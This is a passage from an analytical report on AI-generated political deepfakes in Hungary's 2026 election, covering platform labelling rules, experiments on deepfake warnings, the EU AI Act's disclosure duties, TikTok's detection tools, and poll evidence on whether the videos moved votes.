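BrüsszelÜzem clearly broke the labelling rule, because its newsreader looked like a real person. Its bulletins were less clearly a fake authoritative source, since they came from a programme that never existed. A bulletin with a real channel's logo would have been a clearer case. But an invented expert diagnosing a candidate for prime minister surely misleads people about a matter of public importance.

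TikTok therefore had grounds to remove both sets of videos. It told NewsGuard it acted because the accounts belonged to a covert influence operation, so its removals don't show how it would have judged the videos themselves.

Other platforms had different policies. YouTube says it removes videos that misrepresent a candidate even if they are labelled, while Meta announced in 2024 that it would label deepfakes instead of removing them. Meta didn't always do so in Hungary, where Voltsichina and colleagues found three Facebook pages with unlabelled AI-generated videos of politicians, and Meta removed two of the pages.

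### How a video gets its label

Most labels depend on the creator's honesty. Creators can switch on TikTok's AI label when they post. Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content* describes the switch as intended for content that AI wholly generated or significantly edited. Creators can also label a video with their own caption, watermark or sticker. TikTok's advertising policy, *Misleading and false content*, defines "significantly modified" as changed beyond minor tweaks, which includes substantial alterations to real footage.

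Software can also add a label, using a system called Content Credentials. An AI tool attaches a record of how the file was made, and a platform that supports the system can read the record and label the video. Fortune (2024) reported that TikTok adopted Content Credentials in May 2024 and said it was the first video-sharing platform to do so. But anyone can record the screen while a video plays, which produces a new file without the record.

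A creator who wants people to believe a fake video is real has a good reason to leave the labelling switch off and can easily avoid the automatic label. Labels are therefore most likely to be missing from the videos that depend on deceiving viewers.

### Deepfakes that work despite a warning

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether people still rely on a deepfake after reading that it is fake. Its three experiments had 175 and 275 participants in the United States and 223 in Britain.

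In the first two, participants watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seems to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. The researchers had filmed an actor and swapped in another actor's face. A control group saw a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

Before watching the deepfake, some participants read that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with a short explanation of the term. Afterwards, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The midpoint, 0, meant "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer for someone who disregards the video.

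In the first experiment, warned viewers of the deepfake averaged 0.87 and the control group averaged −0.40. The difference was 0.96 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.28), which psychologists would call large. Warned viewers also thought Carter less suitable for public office. But nobody in this experiment saw the deepfake without a warning, so the results could not show how much the warning helped.

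The second experiment could, and it also included a real version of the confession and a general warning, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos".

| Warning | Deepfake: average guilt rating | Deepfake: judged Carter guilty because of the video | Real video: average guilt rating | Real video: judged Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 86.5% | 2.18 | 89.7% |
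| General | 0.73 | 62.5% | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Specific | 0.62 | 47.1% | 1.29 | 65.8% |

The control group's average rating was −0.29, and 10.4% judged Carter guilty because of the video. Compared with this group, the deepfake without a warning raised the average rating by 2.43 points, making it about as damaging as the real confession. The specific warning removed a little over 60% of that effect, leaving an increase of 0.91 points, or 0.60 standard deviations (interval 0.14 to 1.05).

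The general warning lowered the guilt ratings nearly as much, but it did not make viewers more likely to think the deepfake was fake. It also made the real confession less convincing. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings because they could make people cynical about all video. A specific warning can do similar damage if it is wrong, since many people who read it before the real video suspected a deepfake.

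In the third experiment, the researchers used generative AI to make a two-minute video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. Because of the video, 87.5% of viewers who got no warning believed this, compared with 56% of those who got the specific warning. The average rating among warned viewers was 1.04, compared with 2.00 among people who saw a real version without a warning, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations (interval 0.15 to 0.91).

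Some participants didn't believe the warning, but this explains only part of the result. Among warned viewers who said they thought the video was a deepfake, between 45% and 54% still relied on it, depending on the experiment. This comparison is less reliable than the others because these viewers were not a random group. Most of them also said they were suspicious because of something in the video, such as a visual flaw, and not because of the warning.

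### How strong the evidence is

Clark and Lewandowsky write that most participants relied on the deepfake even after an explicit warning. The shares were 53%, 47% and 56%, so "about half" would be more accurate. Some groups were also small; only 34 people in the second experiment saw the deepfake with the specific warning.

A more serious difficulty is that Carter doesn't exist. When a character in a film confesses, viewers conclude that he did it, although they know that an actor is speaking. Participants may have treated Carter's confession similarly, as part of a story that the researchers wanted them to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, but found no sign of it in the participants' written explanations. Participants also had almost no information about Carter to base an answer on apart from the video.

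In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave participants more information and used much larger groups. Clark and Lewandowsky were among the authors, so this is not an independent replication. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in Britain read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, including a statement by a local politician. About four in five then watched a deepfake in which a witness names that politician as the driver.

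The warning stayed on the screen for at least five seconds and said that the video's content was "likely to be false". It reduced guilt scores by about 0.76 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second, judging by the published test statistics. Viewers who saw the warning still thought the politician was guiltier than people who had seen no video did.

Spearing and colleagues also tried discrediting the witness. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. With both the warning and the fraud convictions, the video still had about half the effect of an unwarned video of the doctor.

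They suggest that people dislike gaps in their account of an event. A viewer who rejects the accusation no longer knows who was driving, and may go back to blaming the only person named. If this is right, a correction should work better when it gives a different explanation, though the experiments did not test that.

These studies show that labels can help. Clark and Lewandowsky also cite an experiment in which AI labels reduced belief in online content but had little effect on whether people said they would engage with it. This is consistent with people enjoying and sharing a labelled clip without believing it.

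In a study in the United States and the Netherlands, deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted, even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake (Petrova, 2026, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*). Fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

### What labels do to unlabelled videos

If TikTok labels some fakes, viewers may assume that a video without a label is real. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. It would have helped BrüsszelÜzem, because someone used to seeing labels on Hunywood's clips might have thought a news bulletin without one was real.

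Spearing and colleagues cite research that found this effect, but also several studies in which warnings about AI made people trust both true and false information less. Their own results fit the second finding better, since warned participants also considered the voiceover less reliable. *Seeing is not believing*, the experiment with disclosed AI clips, also suggests this.

Both effects could occur on the same platform. People may rely on labels they see occasionally but start doubting everything if they see dozens a day. Nobody measured either effect among Hungarian TikTok users, so it is unknown whether Hunywood's labels made the bulletins look more or less trustworthy.

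### From the experiments to a TikTok feed

TikTok's labels were probably less effective than the warnings in these experiments. Participants read a prominent warning before the video started, whereas a TikTok user sees a small notice while the video is playing, or misses it.

A label can't help viewers who miss it. If only a third of viewers noticed the label (an invented figure) and reacted like the participants in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the share relying on the deepfake would fall from 86.5% to about 73%, compared with 47% if everyone noticed it.

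The TikTok videos were probably also less effective than those in the experiments. Clark and Lewandowsky excluded participants who could not answer a question about the video's content, so the rest had paid attention, but many TikTok users watch a clip for only a few seconds. Hungarians also had firm opinions about Magyar, which a short clip is less likely to change, while participants were seeing John Carter for the first time. The experiments measured reactions immediately afterwards, so they can't show what people would remember on election day.

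The closest Hungarian counterpart to the confession videos is Magyar's fake pension speech, which Balázs Orbán posted on Facebook. Like them, it shows a politician apparently incriminating himself. The experiments give good reason to think that a prominent label would have weakened the video without making it harmless. Fidesz supporters might have accepted that the speech was fake and still believed that the plan it described was real.

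The results apply much less to Hunywood. A viewer who knows that Johnny Depp never mentioned Hungarian electricity has no confession to believe. The viewer could still believe the claim about prices, but Fidesz was making that claim everywhere. A label would have mattered even less for the execution film, which most adults presumably recognised as fiction.

### The EU's labelling duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make AI systems to ensure that AI-generated video carries a mark that software can read. People and organisations that use AI to produce a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, unless the use is purely personal. An obviously satirical or fictional work needs only a disclosure that doesn't spoil it.

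These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, almost four months after the Hungarian election, so they did not apply during the campaign. Demény and colleagues note that Hungarian law did not require private individuals or media companies to label AI-generated content.

The duty to disclose deepfakes began on schedule. The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, but only to give makers of existing AI systems more time to add machine-readable marks. CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) reports that the EU started introducing the labelling rules in August.

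Article 50 would have made the most difference to the pension speech, because it was posted by a known politician whom the authorities could have held responsible. Hunywood's clips already had labels. BrüsszelÜzem's operator was anonymous, so a regulator would have had nobody to fine. There might also have been a dispute about whether the newsreader was legally a deepfake, since the Act's definition requires a resemblance to existing people, objects, places, entities or events.

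Fidesz could have argued that the execution film was obviously fiction. It would still have had to disclose the use of AI, but perhaps only discreetly.

The Act does not make TikTok responsible for deepfakes that people create with other companies' tools. Demény and colleagues explain that a different law, the EU's Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce election risks and lets them choose how.

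NMHH is one of the Hungarian authorities that supervise the AI Act, so it has a role in enforcing disclosure. In its post-election report, NMHH said its powers over disinformation might need clarifying. Experts warned that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could weaken enforcement of the labelling rules, according to Euronews' *Az EU kötelezte a techcégeket a deepfake-ek jelölésére* (2026).

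### TikTok's likeness-detection tool

In November 2026, TikTok launched a tool worldwide that finds AI-generated videos of people who have not consented to them. CP24 reports that the tool is for politicians and accounts with many followers, and that TikTok is introducing it gradually before the 2027 elections in countries including France, Italy and Greece.

Users must sign up for TikTok's detection tool. *Új ellenőrzést vezet be a TikTok, lecsap a deepfake hasonmásokra* (Sándor, 2026) explains that in the American trial in July, they confirmed their identity with a live selfie and an identity card, which the verification company Jumio checked. TikTok then scans its platform for their likeness. *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (Kitson, 2026) adds that the tool notifies them of suspicious videos or accounts, which they can report to TikTok's staff.

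The tool could have caught Hunywood's fakes of Jake Paul, Johnny Depp and Leonardo DiCaprio only if the three men had signed up and someone working for them had followed up on the notifications. A foreign celebrity may not bother to pursue a Hungarian clip with 8,000 views.

Magyar would have had a much stronger motive to use the tool. He might have found the AI-generated version of himself under "truth serum" on one of the TikTok channels that Lakmusz monitored. He could also have found any copies of the pension speech on TikTok, but not the original on Facebook.

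The bulletins would have been harder to catch, because Magyar's face appeared only in real footage and an invented newsreader cannot sign up. The soldiers in the execution film and the invented voters in the street interviews cannot sign up either.

Finding a fake doesn't guarantee its removal either. In March 2026, YouTube opened a similar tool to a pilot group of politicians. They can use it to request removal, but YouTube may keep parody and satire online, according to *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*. If TikTok makes such exceptions, Hunywood's operator could have claimed that the Depp clip was a joke.

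TikTok also launched a free tool that lets anyone upload a file to check whether it was made with AI. The tool looks for invisible watermarks and other data added by ByteDance's own apps, so it cannot identify AI videos made with other companies' tools. It would have missed Fidesz's execution film, whose makers used Google's models.

Another plan may work better against networks like the Hungarian ones. Biometric Update's *TikTok's AI message blurs the line between creativity and security* reports that in July TikTok promised to test better detection of AI spam accounts that post on subjects where they could damage public trust. Such a system could find an account like BrüsszelÜzem without recognising anyone's face.

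## Whether the videos moved votes

Fidesz lost by a wide margin. Tisza won 53.18% of the party vote and 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, while Fidesz and its ally KDNP won 38.61% and 52 seats. Their vote share was 15.5 points lower than in 2022. Turnout was 78.99%, the highest since Hungary became a democracy in 1990.

### The polls before and during the TikTok videos

Most of the accounts in the TikTok network NewsGuard identified opened in January 2026, so polls from late 2025 show where the parties stood beforehand. The table gives Tisza's lead over Fidesz in percentage points among people who named a party, using each pollster's latest poll from each period. A minus sign means Fidesz led.

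| Pollster | November–December 2025 | March 2026 | Last poll before the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Research Centre | 17 | 19 | 17 |
| Medián | 10 | 23 | 18 |
| Závecz Research | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Publicus | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| IDEA | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| Nézőpont | −7 | −6 | −6 |

These pollsters interview only people who live in Hungary, and Tisza won by about 19 points among voters there. The first five pollsters came within 7 points of that margin, while Nézőpont, which is close to Fidesz, missed it by 25.

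On average, the first five had Fidesz at 38.6% in late 2025 and 38.4% in their last polls. Tisza rose from 49.0% to 53.3%, apparently by drawing support from smaller parties, whose combined share fell from 12.4% to 8.3%. The polls therefore show no sign that Fidesz gained support while the TikTok videos were circulating, or that the videos drove its supporters away.

The averages leave out people who named no party. Hallam (2026), in *Hungary voters want new EU approach, tough stance on Ukraine*, reports that Fidesz had the support of 30% of all respondents in IDEA's last poll. It had 37% among those who named a party, so about a fifth of respondents must have named none.

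Polls are also too imprecise to detect a small effect. If, hypothetically, the TikTok network reached 500,000 voters and one in 100 switched from Tisza to Fidesz because of it, those 5,000 switches would have narrowed the gap by 10,000 votes, or 0.16 percentage points. The margin of error on a lead in a poll of 1,000 people is roughly 6 points. Tisza's actual lead in the party vote was about 928,000 votes.

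### Whether the war message spread

In its analysis of the defeat, Political Capital argues that Fidesz's war message did not get far beyond the party's own voters. Part of its evidence is a survey by the research institute Policy Solutions, in which the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. Political Capital doesn't give the sample sizes or the exact question. If Policy Solutions interviewed 1,000 randomly chosen people each year, the margin of error on the 17-point fall would be about 4 points, so chance could not explain it.

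The fall is good evidence that Fidesz failed to make the country more afraid of war. It is weaker evidence about the videos' effect, because the fear might have fallen further without them. Ágnes Urbán, who heads the media research group Mérték Media Monitor, argues in Lakmusz's *Experts' takeaways from the Hungarian election* (2026) that Fidesz could no longer escalate. During the 2024 campaign, public television had already shown which parts of Budapest an atomic bomb would destroy, and everything after that seemed less frightening.

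Political Capital also cites the late-March Medián survey, in which 62% rejected the claim that Ukraine and its Western allies were trying to draw Hungary into the war. Undecided voters matter most here because Fidesz needed to win them over, and Political Capital reports that 53% of them thought the claim was false and 23% thought it was true.

The same undecided voters tended to blame Ukraine (37%) more than the Hungarian government (28%) for the tension between the two countries. Fidesz's general hostility to Ukraine may have appealed to them more than its specific claim about the war. But if the sample included about 150 undecided voters, for example, a nine-point gap could easily be due to chance.

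Asking the same question throughout the campaign would have been more informative. The 21 Research Centre asked whether Tisza would lead Hungary into the war, and 23% said yes while 54% said no. The Warsaw think tank OSW says the interviews took place between 28 January and 2 February, more than two weeks before Fidesz released the execution film. Repeating the question in April would have shown whether the belief had spread. Medián's March question was too different to serve as a comparison.

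### Magyar's larger online audience

Political Capital also compared the 50 most popular Facebook posts on each side between 13 January and 13 March. Magyar's had 4.8 million interactions (reactions, comments and shares) and Orbán's had 2.8 million. In the last week of the campaign, Magyar posted 61 times to Orbán's 81 but got about 50% more interactions, or about twice as many per post.

The pattern was similar when researchers included TikTok. From 20 January to 20 February, Magyar posted far less than Orbán on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok but received twice as many reactions, according to an analysis by the monitoring group 20K cited in Lakmusz's *Russian disinformation campaigns against Hungarian opposition figures*.

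The anonymous TikTok accounts also had a small audience compared with Magyar's own. In early March, the Polish analysis group Res Futura estimated that his videos had received nearly 16 million views within days, according to Telex's *Polish analysis finds that Orbán has lost the digital battle against Magyar* (2026). The network NewsGuard identified had about 10 million views after roughly two months.

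These figures show that Magyar held people's attention better than Orbán did, but not how many votes this gained him, because one enthusiastic supporter can like and share dozens of posts. They also cover only the leaders' own pages, so they don't measure how people responded to videos from accounts that hid any connection they had to the campaign.

### Explanations for the defeat

Tisza already led by 14 points in the 21 Research Centre's polling in early April 2025, and by 18 points in June. Fidesz had only begun using AI-generated material in earnest that spring, Google and Meta had not yet stopped political advertising, and most of the TikTok accounts did not exist. These developments therefore did not create Tisza's lead, though they could have widened it or stopped it from shrinking.

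Discontent over living standards fits the timing much better. The Elephant's *Viktor Orbán's election loss shows the limits of his propaganda machine* (2026) notes that Hungary's economy had barely grown since 2022 and that its inflation had been the highest in the EU. In a survey cited by OSW (2026), 69% of respondents said that living conditions had worsened. Nearly all opposition voters said so, while government supporters were much more positive, so some people probably judged the economy by their politics rather than the reverse.

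Urbán also mentions that Viktor Zsiday, who argued that economic data could predict the election, forecast Fidesz's vote fairly accurately. If the economy alone could predict the vote, propaganda would have had little effect on it. But one good forecast is weak evidence for this, and economic hardship can't explain why voters chose Tisza over the other opposition parties.

Corruption and the presidential pardon scandal of early 2024 may help explain that choice. Péter Krekó, the director of Political Capital, told Lakmusz that the scandal had broken Fidesz's strategy of campaigning on moral panic. Tisza began to rise at about the same time and won 30% in the European election that June. The timing supports Krekó, but the scandal also brought Magyar into politics, so it is hard to separate anger at Fidesz from the appeal of a credible opponent.

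The Medián survey directly supports the claim that Fidesz's war message appealed mainly to loyal voters. Fidesz insiders described the same problem to the investigative centre Direkt36, whose investigation Telex published as *We were deceiving ourselves* (2026). According to the article, Fidesz turned to the subject of Ukraine in January because its promises of tax cuts and pensions had not raised its support. A survey by its favoured research institute, Századvég, had found that the war ranked high among people's worries. By early March, Fidesz politicians could see that the subject was not really resonating.

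People can also agree with part of a message and still vote against the party behind it. Kyiv Independent's *Most Magyar voters against Hungary aiding Ukraine* (2026) reports that in a survey two weeks after the election, Magyar's voters largely opposed giving Ukraine military or financial aid. Years of Fidesz campaigning may have contributed to this view, but the view gave them little reason to vote for Fidesz, because Tisza also said it would not send weapons.

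Magyar's online following is well documented, but there is less evidence of how it affected votes. *'Fabricating proof'* (Desmarais, 2026) quotes the researcher Konrad Bleyer-Simon as saying that going "village to village" made Tisza much stronger. Engagement figures can't show whether Tisza won its supporters on Facebook or won them in person before they engaged with it there.

Some on the losing side attributed Magyar's reach to the platforms. *Facebook Exposed* (2026), published by the pro-Fidesz newspaper Magyar Nemzet, reports that Jerzy Kwaśniewski, head of the Polish legal institute Ordo Iuris, said algorithms appeared to favour Magyar and platforms may have restricted right-wing content. High reach doesn't establish that platforms favoured him, because recommendation systems generally promote posts that people react to. An audit would have to compare how widely a platform showed posts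 with similar early reactions.

There is much less evidence for a backlash against AI-generated content. Medián found widespread disapproval but didn't ask whether it had changed anyone's vote. Urbán thinks Fidesz started using AI "too early and in too cheap a way", and says that even commenters on pro-government pages objected. If many Fidesz supporters had left the party over this, its share in the polls should have fallen, but on average it didn't.

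A backlash could instead have brought Fidesz's opponents out to vote. Urbán suspects researchers focused too much on people who were convinced by propaganda and too little on those, especially the young, who were provoked by it into political activity. The high turnout is consistent with this, but people had many other reasons to vote in an election that might end 16 years of Fidesz government.

Fidesz's campaign manager, Balázs Orbán, also blamed turnout. Two days after the vote, he told the party's candidates that Fidesz could have won with the votes it got if fewer people had voted, according to someone present who spoke to Direkt36. This is doubtful. Turnout rose by 9.4 points from 2022, or about 760,000 people. Even if Tisza had received that many fewer votes, it would have won the party vote by about 2.62 million to 2.46 million.

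### Why a defeat doesn't prove the videos failed

Fidesz may have gained votes from its videos even though it lost. Its polling average was almost the same just before the election as in late 2025. This could mean that the videos had no effect, or that they kept some discouraged supporters from abandoning the party or staying at home while other events were pushing them away. Political Capital believes that anti-Ukrainian messages still mobilised the party's base, but its survey measured whether people believed those messages, not whether the messages made them vote.

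Political Capital's assessments of the campaign have varied. Two days before the election, it called the impact of AI-generated content "massive", mainly because of how many people had seen it and how uncertain it had made them. Later in April, it took Fidesz's 36% of the domestic vote as a sign that the party's campaign had had a significant impact. In its longer analysis of Fidesz's defeat, it then concluded that the war videos were unlikely to have achieved their intended effect.

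The longer analysis uses the same Medián survey on AI-generated content as the pre-election report, so its change of view did not come from new data about viewers. Fidesz's 36% is also weak evidence that the videos moved votes. Most pollsters had put the party at about that level or slightly higher since before the TikTok accounts opened, and after 16 years in government it would have kept many voters without AI-generated videos.

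Fidesz's decision to keep using the videos isn't evidence that they worked, because the party had poor information about how its campaign was going. In early March, Századvég forecast that Fidesz would win 54 of the 106 constituencies at worst and 66 at best. It won ten. A few days before the vote, another Századvég survey put the party two points ahead. Leaders who trusted these figures had little reason to question their methods.

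A video that persuaded people in February might not have changed their votes in April. By Political Capital's count, total plays of the execution film on the two Fidesz pages rose by less than 3% after 10 March, so nearly all of them came more than a month before the election. The count doesn't include people who heard about the film from the news or from Magyar's protests.

Fülöp and Teczár (2026), in *Orbán’s Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick*, call it "empirically unprovable" that disinformation did or did not decide an election. They write for Lakmusz, whose work would look better if disinformation had failed. They are probably right about all of a campaign's false claims taken together, which reached people through many channels over several years. The effect of a particular group of videos is easier to study, as long as researchers plan the study before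 the vote.

### What a sound estimate would need

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the TikTok videos on the Hungarian vote. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of how TikTok shapes Americans' views of China, suggests how researchers could have done it. The study compared people who watched videos by pro-China influencers or Chinese state media with people who watched placebo videos on unrelated subjects. Some participants could scroll past videos, as people do on TikTok.

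The placebo group shows what viewers would have thought anyway. The scrolling group helps to correct for people in experiments often watching clips they would otherwise skip. The study reports one unexpected negative effect, so a design like this can also detect videos that backfire. In earlier work cited by the study, one field experiment found that TikTok influencers had substantial effects on attitudes to American politics, while another study found relatively limited effects from YouTube's recommendation algorithm.

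A Hungarian version would need at least three groups chosen at random. The first would watch the campaign's AI-generated videos, the second would hear the same claims from a real politician, and the third would watch something unrelated. Comparing the first group with the third would measure the effect of the videos, and comparing the first with the second would show whether AI added to the effect of the message. Researchers would need to survey everyone again after the election to find out whether and how they had voted.

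The experiment would have to be very large. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ in the share voting for Fidesz, using the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group should be about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Each group would need about 1,500 people to detect a rise from 38% to 43%, and about 37,000 to detect a rise from 38% to 39%. Asking people about their voting plans beforehand would reduce these numbers, because most voters don't change their minds during a campaign. Researchers would also have to justify showing people false claims shortly before an election, and correct those claims before anyone voted. The correction would interfere with measuring the effect on votes.

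Even a successful experiment would measure only how the videos affected people who watched them. To estimate the effect on the election, researchers would also need to know how many voters watched the videos on TikTok, how often, and which party those voters already supported. TikTok has most of this information. Researchers could link the viewing histories of users who consent to surveys taken before and after the vote.

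Viewing histories alone would not show whether the videos changed votes, because people who already supported Fidesz might have been more likely to watch anti-Magyar videos. TikTok's removals could help researchers separate the two effects. If the company had banned some of the accounts at a time unrelated to campaign events, researchers could have compared users who saw the videos shortly before the ban with similar users who would have been shown them shortly afterwards.

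Researchers can still test experimentally whether the videos persuade Hungarians, but they can no longer measure how the videos affected people who did not yet know who would win, or who had not spent months hearing about the fakes.

### The case for continuing concern

Krekó and colleagues describe the AI-driven campaign as "only partially successful" but still expect others to copy it. Their argument is reasonable, because such videos are cheap to make and a gain of 0.16 points, which would have made no difference to Fidesz in 2026, could decide a nearly tied election.

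They also think fake audio recordings might have shifted some voters towards the party Smer in Slovakia's 2023 election. In Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. It caused considerable confusion, but Connolly won. There is no measurement of the effect on votes in either case. The Irish deepfake posed a danger that the Hungarian videos mostly did not, because a false report about who is standing can mislead voters without changing their political opinions.

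Hungarian voters may also have been unusually hard to mislead. They had seen AI-generated political content for about a year, and Urbán calls the campaign an exciting media education project in which even her 82-year-old mother asked what AI was. Magyar knew Fidesz's methods from the inside and warned his supporters about smears before they appeared. Political Capital compares this to inoculation and cites psychological research in which such warnings made people more resistant to manipulation. It did not measure how well the warnings worked on Hungarian voters, but an electorate that received no such warnings could well be easier to mislead.

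Demény and colleagues worry that the emotional effects of realistic fakes can persist after people learn the truth. Fülöp and Teczár similarly write that the frightening images in the war videos stayed with viewers for some time, even though the videos were easy to recognise as AI-generated. But they warn against assuming that disinformation will always sway voters unless someone counters it with equal force.

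The false claims may matter even where they won no votes. In late March, 67% of Fidesz voters told Medián it was definitely true that Ukraine was trying to draw Hungary into the war. Krekó expects that some voters who believed a Tisza victory would bring war within months will notice that it hasn't and may turn away from Fidesz. Interviewing the same people again would show whether they had changed their minds about the claim or the party.
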